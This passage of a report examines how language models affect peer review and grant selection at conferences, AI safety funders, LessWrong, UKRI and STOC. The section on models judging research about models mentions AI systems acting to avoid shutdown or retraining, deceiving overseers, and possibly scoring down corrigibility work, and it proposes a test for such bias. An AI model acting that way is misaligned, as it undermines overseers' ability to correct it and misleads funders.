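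Some of these objections apply to any automatic check that affects decisions. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, separates tests of basic integrity, such as whether the references exist, from tests that stand in for scientific quality, such as whether a study was preregistered (its plan published in advance). Authors will adapt to either kind. They adapt to an integrity test by citing real papers, but adapting to a quality test can mean neglecting theory and exploratory work that the checker does not reward. Hullman doesn't think any test can be made impossible to game, and wants developers to state how they assume each test relates to good science.

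Researchers seem to distinguish between finding machine reviews useful and supporting their official use. In the AAAI survey, 61.5% expected machine reviews to be useful in future, but Baumann and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official machine reviews.

Two trials from 2026 should answer some of the remaining questions. EMNLP, a language-processing conference, shows machine reviews only to authors, after they have responded to the human reviews. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026) says that researchers will compare how useful and accurate different tools are. At NeurIPS, volunteer reviewers were randomly assigned, for each paper they reviewed, to work alone, with a model they could use freely, or with one that guided them. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing how each was written. This will test whether a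 model helps people write better reviews, which ICML's experiment could not determine because so many reviewers ignored the rules. However, NeurIPS reviewers assigned to work alone could still open a chatbot in another window.

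## How AI safety research is selected

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, for example by pursuing goals that nobody gave them. A few specialized funders and government programmes pay for much of it. Researchers publish at conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS, and post a lot of work on online forums, where it gets no formal review.

The conferences review safety papers the same way as other papers, so the results from ICLR and ICML probably apply to them too. The evidence on funders and forums is thin, consisting mostly of published rules, one fund manager's account of a single round, and arguments between forum moderators and users.

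### What the funders have published

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, planned to spend about $40 million through a 2025 call for technical research. According to its *Request for Proposals*, applicants first sent a 300-word pitch. The funder then invited those with promising pitches to send a fuller plan, and expected small grants to need only a short video call after that. Its description of the process contains no rule on AI-written applications or AI-assisted assessment. The funder may need such a rule less than NIH does, because 300 words leave little room for polish and applicants have to discuss their ideas with the funder.

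Coefficient Giving closed a similar call on AI governance in January 2026. According to its *Request for Proposals*, it moved staff time from that call to looking for gaps in the field. A funder that looks for projects is less affected by a surge in applications, but it depends more on whom its staff already know.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 small grants since 2017, closed in August 2026. Its host, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which has full-time staff and typically gives $10,000 to $150,000, according to *Transformative AI Fund*. In the launch announcement, *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds promises quarterly reports on grants but does not mention AI-written applications or AI-assisted assessment.

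Some of the old fund's remaining money is going through a new platform that openly encourages evaluators to use AI. Its founder, Oliver Habryka, expected funders to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. According to *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators get AI tools and a generous budget for language models, and may work however they like. A screening team reads every application, but evaluators don't have to. Evaluators should expect to spend 20 to 30 hours on each round after their first, which would allow less than two minutes per application if 1,000 people applied.

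The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for secure software under its *Safeguarded AI* programme. Innovate UK's summary of the call contains no rule on AI-written bids, though teams are expected to use AI heavily in the work itself. The UK AI Security Institute has run a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

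These funders may have unpublished internal rules, but an applicant to most of them would find much less guidance than an applicant to NIH or UKRI.

### A hundred applications on corrigibility

The manager of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a very small fund, has described how AI-written applications looked and how a model judged them. The fund supports work on corrigibility, which is roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. It had $50,000 to $150,000 to give in its first round and received over 100 applications requesting more than $2.4 million in total.

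In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager reports reading each application and recording a first opinion. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, then assessed 93 of them using the manager's draft criteria.

| First opinions | Share of applications | Manager later adopted Claude's view |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 73% | Not applicable |
| Both favourable, to different degrees | 6% | Not applicable |
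| Manager favourable, Claude not | 11% | 9% |
| Claude favourable, manager not | 9% | 4% |

The 73% agreement is less impressive than it looks. The manager had dismissed about 75% of applications and points out that rejecting all of them would have produced slightly higher agreement. Claude rejected nearly half of the applications that the manager initially liked.

The manager eventually sided with Claude in about two-thirds of their disagreements over whether an application was promising. Claude may have noticed real weaknesses, or its detailed explanations may simply have been persuasive. Nobody will know which until the funded projects produce results, and the rejected ones may never be carried out.

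Obvious machine-written prose counted against an applicant. The manager considered it fairly harmless if the reason was weak English or a busy schedule, but saw other possible reasons, such as low motivation, poor judgement or an AI agent sent out to find money, as warning signs. UKRI forbids its assessors to speculate in this way. The manager admits that penalising such prose makes it harder to fund brilliant outsiders who cannot write a compelling application, and sees no way to avoid this.

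Many applications were similar. Many applicants wanted to show that current models sometimes resist correction, which the manager considered easy and not very interesting. Almost nobody proposed philosophical or mathematical work. Language models could have caused the similarity, but so could newcomers reading the same introductory material. The fund has no earlier round to compare with.

### LessWrong and machine-written posts

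LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and discuss their work. Its 2025 *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-generated text. Established users could submit it if they vouched for it, avoided the typical style of a chatbot and spent at least a minute checking and editing every 50 words, or 40 minutes for a 2,000-word post.

The moderators replaced these rules in 2026. They admitted that the condition on style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on established ones. According to *New LessWrong Editor!*, authors must now put text that a model wrote or substantially edited in a labelled block. Light editing, code and help with research are exempt. An AI-text detector rejects posts if the text outside these blocks scores above a threshold, including posts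 by established users. The announcement gives neither the threshold nor a false positive rate.

The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony. If a researcher writes "I was surprised by this result", readers learn something about what the researcher expected and how far to trust the finding. A model can add such a sentence even if nobody was surprised. It can also change how confident a claim sounds while tidying the prose, without the author noticing. A general label such as "half AI-written" would not help, because readers still could not tell which statements of confidence were the author's own.

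The moderators also have very little time. One described receiving about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day and spending 5 to 15 minutes in total rejecting them. Working out whether any contained a good idea would take hours. Moderators can sort posts by style that quickly, but this may not work for long. In 2025 a moderator wrote that telling AI-generated submissions from human ones had become much harder within a month or two.

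Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the new rule seemed to cover several of his widely read posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose in his style, and then edits the result. He said he would have broken the rule or published elsewhere rather than label those posts as AI-written. The moderators replied that his posts were fine because they did not read like AI text and the detector had scored them at zero.

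This answer was sensible, but it showed that the rule in practice differs from the written one. Someone who reads the definition carefully might label a post that the moderators would have accepted without a label, and lose readers as a result, since several users said they skip the labelled blocks. The uncertainty is hardest on careful people, as it is with NIH's ban on "substantially developed" applications.

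A user who relied on Claude to put thoughts into ordinary language had already worried about the 2025 rules. The user pointed out that a comment written with Claude's help received 13 upvotes, while an unaided comment in the same discussion received one. Two comments are too few to prove anything, but they illustrate the fairness argument.

The 2026 rule does not address errors in research that a person has written up. The moderators had featured a post on solar storms whose author used language models in the research. A user later reported that an expert they had shown it to thought its plasma physics was "mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended featuring it then conceded that it probably contained more errors than he would have wanted, though he still thought its main argument was sound. The post was not about AI safety, but a safety post with similar errors could be featured in the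 same way.

Too many submissions can also hurt newcomers with worthwhile ideas. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* was written by a regular reader of a neighbouring forum who wanted to give new users a chance but found that most of their long, complicated posts were AI-generated. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to reduce its moderators' workload (Cohen, 2026).

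### Few reviewers

If reviewers rely on the same model, a panel loses much of the benefit of having several members. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three are (0.2³ = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%. If all three instead repeat the verdict of a model that is also wrong 20% of the time, the panel is wrong 20% of the time.

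Two of the three reviewers are enough to cause this, because they form a majority. The panel would then do as well as three independent people only if the model were wrong at most 10.4% of the time.

This arithmetic applies to any field, and NIH also assigns about three reviewers to an application. AI safety may be more exposed because rejected applicants have fewer separate funders to try next. If two funders each wrongly reject a good project 20% of the time, both reject it 4% of the time when their decisions are independent, but 20% of the time when they follow the same model.

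The same few people also work for several of the organizations. Habryka helps run LessWrong, was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and founded Lightcone Commons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another specialized funder, planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million in its main 2026 track with six evaluators, according to *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. A commenter involved in the fund's process said it had used AI in five to ten ways that year, including to suggest improvements to evaluators' notes.

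None of these funders has shown that its evaluators make the same mistakes because they use the same model. The evidence that AI-generated reviews overlap comes from machine-learning conferences in general. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators choose how to use AI, which should keep their judgements more varied than a single compulsory tool would.

AI could instead give a small field more reviewing capacity. Suppose an evaluator and a model each err on 20% of applications, independently. They are both wrong on 4% of applications and disagree on 32%. If the evaluator reviews the disagreements again and gets 80% of them right, the remaining mistakes add 6.4%, for a total error rate of 10.4%. A fund with one evaluator would then be as accurate as a fund with a panel of three.

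The corrigibility fund came close to this procedure, because the manager recorded an opinion before consulting Claude. But Claude's opinion was not independent of the manager's, because Claude worked from the manager's criteria and could see the manager's replies to applicants, which sometimes revealed what the manager thought. When Claude seemed to have missed something, the manager added notes to the criteria and ran a model again. This all probably made the two agree more often. The checks gave the manager a second opinion but did not save time, since they took about 13 hours, or eight minutes per application.

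The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund argues in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that the field needs people who notice important ideas that others have overlooked. He thinks this need is more urgent than the shortage of evaluators' hours, which he doesn't consider the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. An AI model that has learned what funders usually like could be poor at finding such ideas, however many applications it reads.

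The Unjournal's *Grant Proposal* describes a project that could test how well AI models evaluate research by comparing their evaluations with more than 100 by paid experts. The research it covers is in economics and policy, so applying the results to AI safety would require some caution.

### Results that take years to check

It is harder to tell whether people were right to back a safety project than a drug trial or a mathematical proof, because safety research often concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy warned that many techniques that work on near-human-level systems may fail on much more capable ones, which could deceive the people overseeing them. A project can therefore succeed on today's models without showing that its method will work on the more capable systems where it is most needed.

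This makes it hard for reviewers to learn from their mistakes. In the Stanford experiments on natural language processing, experts' scores for an idea barely predicted how it would score after about 100 hours of work. Those were short projects in another field, and anyone could examine their results. Safety reviewers may be no worse at such predictions, but their errors could go unnoticed for years, as could those of any model they had learned to rely on in the meantime.

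The problem is greatest for conceptual work and for plans to control superhuman systems, where a fluent argument may be all a reviewer has to judge. Other safety research is easier to check. Researchers can already test whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model, or whether a method removes dangerous knowledge from one. ARIA wants software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs, and it will have a separate team attack the finished systems. Mistakes in selecting such projects should become apparent fairly soon.

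### Models judging research about models

Conferences and funders normally expect reviewers to withdraw if they have a personal or financial interest in a decision. A language model that reviews safety research may be judging work meant to restrict systems like itself or to expose flaws in its developer's products. Its training could have made it favour that developer, and it might also mark down research that would make models easier to shut down. This is speculative, but Open Philanthropy notes that AI systems sometimes act strategically to avoid being switched off or retrained.

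In the corrigibility round, Claude assessed proposals on a subject in which it had a stake. It was slightly harsher than the manager, taking the less favorable view in 15 of their 25 disagreements. This doesn't show whether self-interest affected its judgment, because there was no comparison with proposals on subjects in which it had no stake.

The manager thought Claude was most stubbornly wrong about two applicants, both established academics. Their applications cited the manager's work superficially and read like AI text. Claude still rated both applicants as promising after the manager pointed this out and added that Pangram's detector had also flagged the text as AI-written. In physics, Liu and colleagues found that two models scored machine-written research plans almost a point higher than human-written ones. Models may simply favor prose that resembles their own, whatever the research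 is about.

A funder could separate these explanations with a fairly cheap experiment. The funder would collect proposals for finding flaws in a named model, make copies that differ only in which model is named, and have models from two companies score them all. If Claude gave lower scores to the proposals about Claude, and OpenAI's model gave lower scores to the proposals about OpenAI's model, self-interest or loyalty to the developer would be a likely reason. A general preference for machine-written prose would not produce that pattern, because the copies would be identical apart from the model's name.

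People in the field have conflicts of interest too. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's closure expected many grants to go to friends and former colleagues of those distributing the money, because the field is so small. AI developers also support safety research through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 projects. A human evaluator can declare an interest and leave the decision to someone else. Similarly, a funder that uses a model to evaluate a proposal can choose one from a company whose products the proposal does not concern, though this would not remove any bias that all models share.

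## Changing the procedure: UKRI's reform and the STOC 2027 rules

Detectors, bans and machine scores deal with the text that applicants and reviewers submit. In autumn 2026, UKRI and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, began trying to rely less on that text. UKRI is changing who judges applications and how many it receives, while STOC wants authors to show that they understand what they submit.

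UKRI gets about 16,000 applications a year. In 2025–26 it took a median of 195 days to process applications for projects that researchers proposed themselves, and it wants to cut this to 90, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026).

On 10 September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to use from October. One is the trial of AI on past applications. Another gives programme directors more choice over how to assess a call, and a third tests separate weights for different criteria. The other five are limits on applications, fewer and larger awards, interviews, peer review by applicants, and initial sorting by staff. According to UKRI's *Improving the funding service*, the combination will vary from call to call.

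### Fewer applications, fewer awards

UKRI manages demand mostly by limiting applications from each university or other research organization, whereas the NIH cap applies to individuals. Salmon reports that one recent call set each organization's limit by the size of its research staff, and another let each organization lead only one application. Such limits are sure to reduce the load on expert reviewers, but they move part of the selection into the universities, where ten people may compete for one place.

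Universities may review these candidates more lightly than UKRI would, which saves some work overall. According to a 2023 evaluation commissioned by UKRI, universities may also be more biased or less experienced at selection, though the evidence on experience was anecdotal. A university with one place has good reason to prefer a professor who often wins grants to a newcomer with an unusual idea, so the limits could make applications more conventional. Applicants can get round a limit by lobbying senior colleagues, or by having a partner university with a spare place lead the project. UKRI never sees the applications that universities hold back, so it can't count the good ones.

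UKRI plans to make fewer, larger and longer awards, but only in its funding for research on government and societal priorities. In *Understanding Changes to the UKRI Funding Strategy*, Couch (2026) welcomes the stability this would give researchers but worries that fewer awards will make it harder for them to take the first step to independence. A panel's mistakes are also more serious when each award is larger.

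Larger awards may not reduce the number of applications. In the model by Bergstrom and Gross, people apply when their chance of success exceeds the effort of applying divided by the reward. If that threshold is 10% and everyone has the same chance, 600 people apply for 60 equal awards. If the funder merges the money into 15 awards, each four times as large, the threshold drops to 2.5% and 600 people still apply. The number falls only if applications for larger awards take more work to write, and language models reduce that work.

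### Interviews and sorting by staff

UKRI intends to verify applicants in person, for example by interview, for higher-risk awards. This mainly addresses gaming. A panel can ask why the sample is so small or what the team will do if the first experiment fails, and someone who submitted a model's plan without understanding it will struggle to answer. Applicants can rehearse with a chatbot, but anyone who rehearses enough to answer well has probably learned the project. In a large team, a fluent colleague could still speak for people who did little of the thinking.

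Interviews add to the overload. If four people interviewed each applicant for half an hour, seeing all 16,000 would take 32,000 person-hours. UKRI can therefore interview only a shortlist, and whoever draws it up still has to rely on the written applications.

Interviews may also disadvantage applicants who work in a second language. Language models had reduced that disadvantage by helping them write polished proposals, but applicants can't use them to polish a live answer, and a panel may mistake a confident speaker for a competent one. UKRI has promised to monitor how its changes affect equality, but its announcement includes no evidence on bias in interviews. UKRI could test for bias by having a second panel score anonymous transcripts and checking which applicants score lower with the panel that saw and heard them.

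UKRI is also testing triage by its own staff, who could reject some applications before any expert reads them. Staff can fairly turn away an application that doesn't fit the call, but most of them can't judge whether a method will work. Applicants can use an AI model to match the wording of the call, so weak proposals may pass while a good one written in unfamiliar terms is rejected. UKRI has not published results yet. It could do what la Caixa did in 2022 and send the applications that staff would have rejected to full review, to see how many win funding.

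### Applicants as reviewers

Distributed peer review has more evidence supporting it than UKRI's other measures. Applicants to a call assess one another's applications, a method astronomers first used to allocate telescope time. The British government plans to extend it to every UKRI research council, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

The main attraction of distributed peer review is that reviewing capacity grows with the number of applications, as Denecke points out in *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review* (2025). If every team reviews eight applications for each one it submits, 100 applications produce 800 reviews and 200 produce 1,600, so each application still gets eight. The duty to review also makes applying more work, since anyone who submitted 40 applications would owe 320 reviews.

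UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets out the rules for one current call. Each team nominates up to two members as reviewers and receives between six and ten applications. The reviewers have four weeks to score each application from 1 to 6 and explain their scores. If they miss the deadline without a good excuse, UKRI rejects their own team's application.

Applicants could mark down their rivals. Suppose a team gives a 1 to each of the eight applications it reviews, when each deserves a 4. If each application gets eight reviews, its average falls by 3/8, or about 0.4 points, which could easily push it below the funding line when scores are close.

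UKRI removes most of the motive to score rivals harshly by dividing the applications into two pools. Teams in pool A review only applications in pool B, and vice versa, and UKRI ranks each pool separately. A harsh score therefore can't improve the ranking of the reviewer's own application. A small motive may remain because UKRI can balance the final awards across research areas, so a team might gain if a rival in its own area ranked lower in the other pool.

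Two teams might also agree to praise each other, so UKRI never assigns a pair of teams to review one another. Each team reviews only teams in the other pool, so trading favours in a circle would take at least four teams: A1 reviews B1, B1 reviews A2, A2 reviews B2 and B2 reviews A1. UKRI doesn't tell applicants who reviewed them, though colluding teams could tell each other.

Independent moderators look at applications with widely differing scores and at reviewers who repeatedly give low scores without clear reasons. They can recommend excluding a review, and UKRI may reject the reviewer's own application. This should catch obvious sabotage. It would probably miss a reviewer who gives a 3 where a 4 was fair and supports it with a page of plausible criticism, which a language model can write in seconds.

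Honest but busy applicants will be tempted to use a model too, and detectors can't reliably enforce UKRI's rule that reviewers may use one only to polish their reviews. Most of the reviewers ICML caught breaking its ban were likewise required to review in order to submit their own papers. Distributed review may therefore relieve overload partly by producing more machine-written reviews.

### What the trials found

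UKRI's pilot took 53% to 65% less time than its typical calls, saving about three months, according to the UK government's report on the UK Metascience Unit's first year. The same reduction would cut UKRI's median of 195 days to between 68 and 92, close to its target. But the pilot covered only one call, as Coe notes in *Metascience comes of age*, and ordinary calls may differ from it in other ways. The time saving is still plausible because the funder does not have to recruit reviewers or convene a panel.

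The pilot also showed that reliability rises with extra reviews, from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. The averaging formula predicts almost exactly this, since a reliability of 0.4 for three reviews implies about 0.18 for one and 0.67 for nine. Single reviews in the pilot were thus no more reliable than those at the least consistent Norwegian funder, but distributed review makes it practical to collect nine of them.

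*Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a more demanding test run by the Volkswagen Foundation, a German funder. The foundation put all 140 proposals in a humanities and cultural studies call through both distributed review and its usual selection by staff and a panel. The 323 applicants who took part reviewed four or five proposals each, so each proposal got about ten reviews.

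The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, but only three were on both lists. Random selection would have given an average overlap of about 0.8. To test how stable the applicants' choices were, the researchers drew 500 new samples from the data. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that, on average, only 5.49 of the ten winners won again. This is similar to the result at NeurIPS, where two committees each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

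Differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores, while differences between proposals accounted for only 9%. The averaging formula gives ten such reviews a reliability of about 0.49, well below the 0.7 in the British pilot. Correcting for each reviewer's harshness would raise the reliability to about 0.55 at best. The call mixed disciplines, so applicants often had to judge work far from their own.

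Distributed review spreads the work more widely but also adds to it. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes* reports that in the Volkswagen trial, the average person spent about 60% less time reviewing, while each proposal received at least three times as much attention in total. The trial's researchers explain on the website Dementia Researcher that the proposals were shorter than usual, which kept the burden on applicants tolerable. With full-length proposals, the extra hours could cancel out much of what the funder saves.

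This is hardest on early-career and part-time researchers. UKRI admits this and lets other team members do the reviewing, but an early-career researcher applying alone may have nobody to nominate. Beginners may also gain the most from reading other people's applications. In the British pilot, 88% of the applicants surveyed thought the process had improved their grant writing.

Researchers worry more about the quality of the reviewers than about the work of reviewing. Two-thirds of those surveyed about the British pilot did not expect it to find appropriate reviewers for their application. Applicants also have to show unpublished plans to competitors, and reviewers do not meet to correct one another's mistakes. Even so, 60% of the unsuccessful applicants in the Volkswagen trial felt positive about taking part again, and submissions rose by 18% in the second round. This suggests that applicants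 are willing to accept the method, but also that the duty to review did little to discourage applications.

Unusual proposals may do no better under this procedure than under a panel. The Volkswagen Foundation ranked proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest scores. This limits the effect of sabotage, but it also discards the score of a lone enthusiast, on which an unusual proposal may depend.

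### Lotteries among fundable applications

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject applications that are not good enough, and the funder chooses at random from the rest. Some funders fund the clear winners first and use the draw only for applications near the funding line. The British Academy began trialling a lottery for its small grants in 2022, in which every application above a quality threshold enters the draw. The UK Metascience Unit has run trials and simulations.

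Lotteries suit proposals with bunched scores because ranking them improves the selection very little. In the earlier example of two proposals worth 95 and 94 points, the panel picked the better one only 59% of the time, so its winner is worth 94.59 points on average, compared with 94.50 if the funder tosses a coin. The panel has a much larger advantage when the proposals are worth 95 and 90 points, with its winner averaging 94.4 points compared with 92.5 for a coin toss.

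Coe is sceptical of partial lotteries. He asks why, if a gap of 0.2 marks is too small to matter, a gap of one mark or ten should be treated differently. He also notes that the reviewing needed to find the cut-off has all the usual faults. The coin example answers the first objection, because the loss grows with the gap and a funder can restrict the draw to proposals whose scores are close enough to keep the loss tiny. To do this, the funder has to know how noisy its scores are, which it can estimate from how much reviewers disagree. The second objection stands, since a lottery can't fund a good proposal that reviewers have already called unfundable.

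After the British Academy's change, applications rose, disproportionately so among Asian and British Asian applicants. If people who had expected a biased panel now thought it worth applying, that is a success for fairness. But it does not reduce overload, and weak applicants have more reason to apply when luck plays a larger part.

Applicants can game a lottery by entering many times. If one in five fundable applications wins, a person with one entry has a 20% chance of an award, and a person with six has a 74% chance of at least one award (1 − 0.8⁶). Language models make it easier to produce six applications that are just good enough to qualify, so a partial lottery needs a limit on applications per person.

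### What STOC asks of authors

The STOC committee changed its rules because AI had made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes three worries: too many papers, more mediocre ones, and talks by people who can't answer questions about their own results. Submissions to two other theory conferences had risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and those to ICLR had tripled to 60,000. The committee's 99 members debated the rules and adopted them by vote. They describe the rules as experiments.

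| Rule for 2027 | Main reason | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| At most five submissions per author | Keeps the number of papers manageable | Divide papers among colleagues and leave some names off |
| Authors' names visible | Authors stand behind their work, and conflicts of interest are easier to avoid | Add a famous co-author |
| Papers public at submission | Discourages rushed drafts and lets reviewers use AI without a leak | Post a rushed draft anyway |
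| Video by an author | Shows whether an author understands the result | Learn a script that a model wrote |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers, with disclosure | Helps with research, writing and checking | Understate what the model did |

Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five, from about 800 at each of the two previous editions to 1,665 on STOC's public list in November 2026. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600. The limit may have prevented some submissions, but a cap has little effect when the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers.

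CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, has a much looser limit of 25 papers per author but added a stricter rule for newcomers. For 2027, an author may submit only one paper on which no author has the publication record to serve as a reviewer. Like distributed review, this ties submissions to the supply of reviewers. It also means that a beginner with two good ideas must choose between them or find an established co-author for one.

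STOC's rule that papers be made public removes the main reason that NIH and UKRI give for restricting reviewers' use of AI, which is the risk of leaking confidential work. Reviewers still need the authors' consent to use a model under STOC's call for papers. Grant applicants have more to lose from publication, since a competitor could carry out their plan first, so funders can't easily copy the publication rule.

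Showing reviewers the authors' names is a more doubtful choice. Names make it easier to hold people responsible, but a famous one can sway reviewers. Reviewers who are unsure whether a paper's authors understood it will probably give well-known people the benefit of the doubt.

### Twenty minutes on camera

The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author explaining the problem, the main ideas and the hardest steps. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn, according to its *Author Video Instructions*. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

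The video tests understanding better than a detector does, but less well than a conversation would. A person who can explain a proof clearly for 25 minutes usually understands at least its outline. But an author can read out a model's explanation, and reviewers can't ask follow-up questions. A five-minute call in which a reviewer chose the questions would be harder to fake, and could be used at least for papers that arouse suspicion.

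Watching all 1,665 videos, at 25 minutes each, would also take almost 700 hours, or seven hours for every committee member if only one person watches each. Reviewers will probably skip many of them unless they have doubts about a paper. Even so, having to make a video adds work to each submission, which may deter people who would otherwise send in whatever a model produced.

A correct and important proof could lose its place because its author speaks badly. The committee would reply that a conference exists partly so that people can meet and learn from each other, and a speaker who can't explain the result contributes little to that. This is a fair reason to refuse someone a talk, but a weaker reason to refuse to recognize the theorem. Accepting a paper normally provides both the talk and the recognition, but STOC could separate them by publishing some papers without a talk.

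STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027. Acceptance figures won't show whether the videos helped, because nobody knows which papers the committee would have chosen without them. Asking reviewers to record a score before and after watching would show how often a video changed their minds. FOCS, the other main theory conference, is already surveying theorists about how it should change, according to Scott Aaronson's introduction to Braverman's guest post, *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026).

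### Three papers and a blackboard

Committees that hire theorists face the same problem. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that these committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example in a blackboard talk.

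Other evidence about a candidate is becoming less useful. Theory papers list authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't indicate who did the work. Candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees start judging them by those disclosures. Recommendation letters have always needed some interpretation, and Fortnow thinks language models now write many of them.

Limits of this kind are already common in Europe. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that the German and Dutch research funders judge applicants' records by a few selected publications, and that many hiring committees ask for three. She argues that candidates under such a rule care only about their three best papers, because the rest don't count.

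The rule still rewards writing many papers, because a candidate with more papers can choose better ones. Suppose each AI-assisted paper has a 5% chance of being outstanding. Someone who writes three has a 14% chance of having at least one outstanding paper, and someone who writes 30 has a 79% chance. The blackboard talk therefore matters more than the limit, because a candidate who wrote 30 papers has to understand the three they chose as well as a candidate who wrote only three.

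The cut-off date also favours older candidates. A researcher with 20 papers from before July 2026 can submit all of them and three more, while someone who started a doctorate that autumn can submit three in total. This advantage will fade as the old papers age, but it disadvantages new researchers, whose job prospects AI has made most uncertain.

Testing understanding takes up faculty time. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, makes its own suggestions for review and hiring, and warns that such changes may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. A department with 30 candidates would need 810 hours if three people each spent three hours on each of three papers per candidate. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates for a single paper, and he isn't sure that someone always read it.
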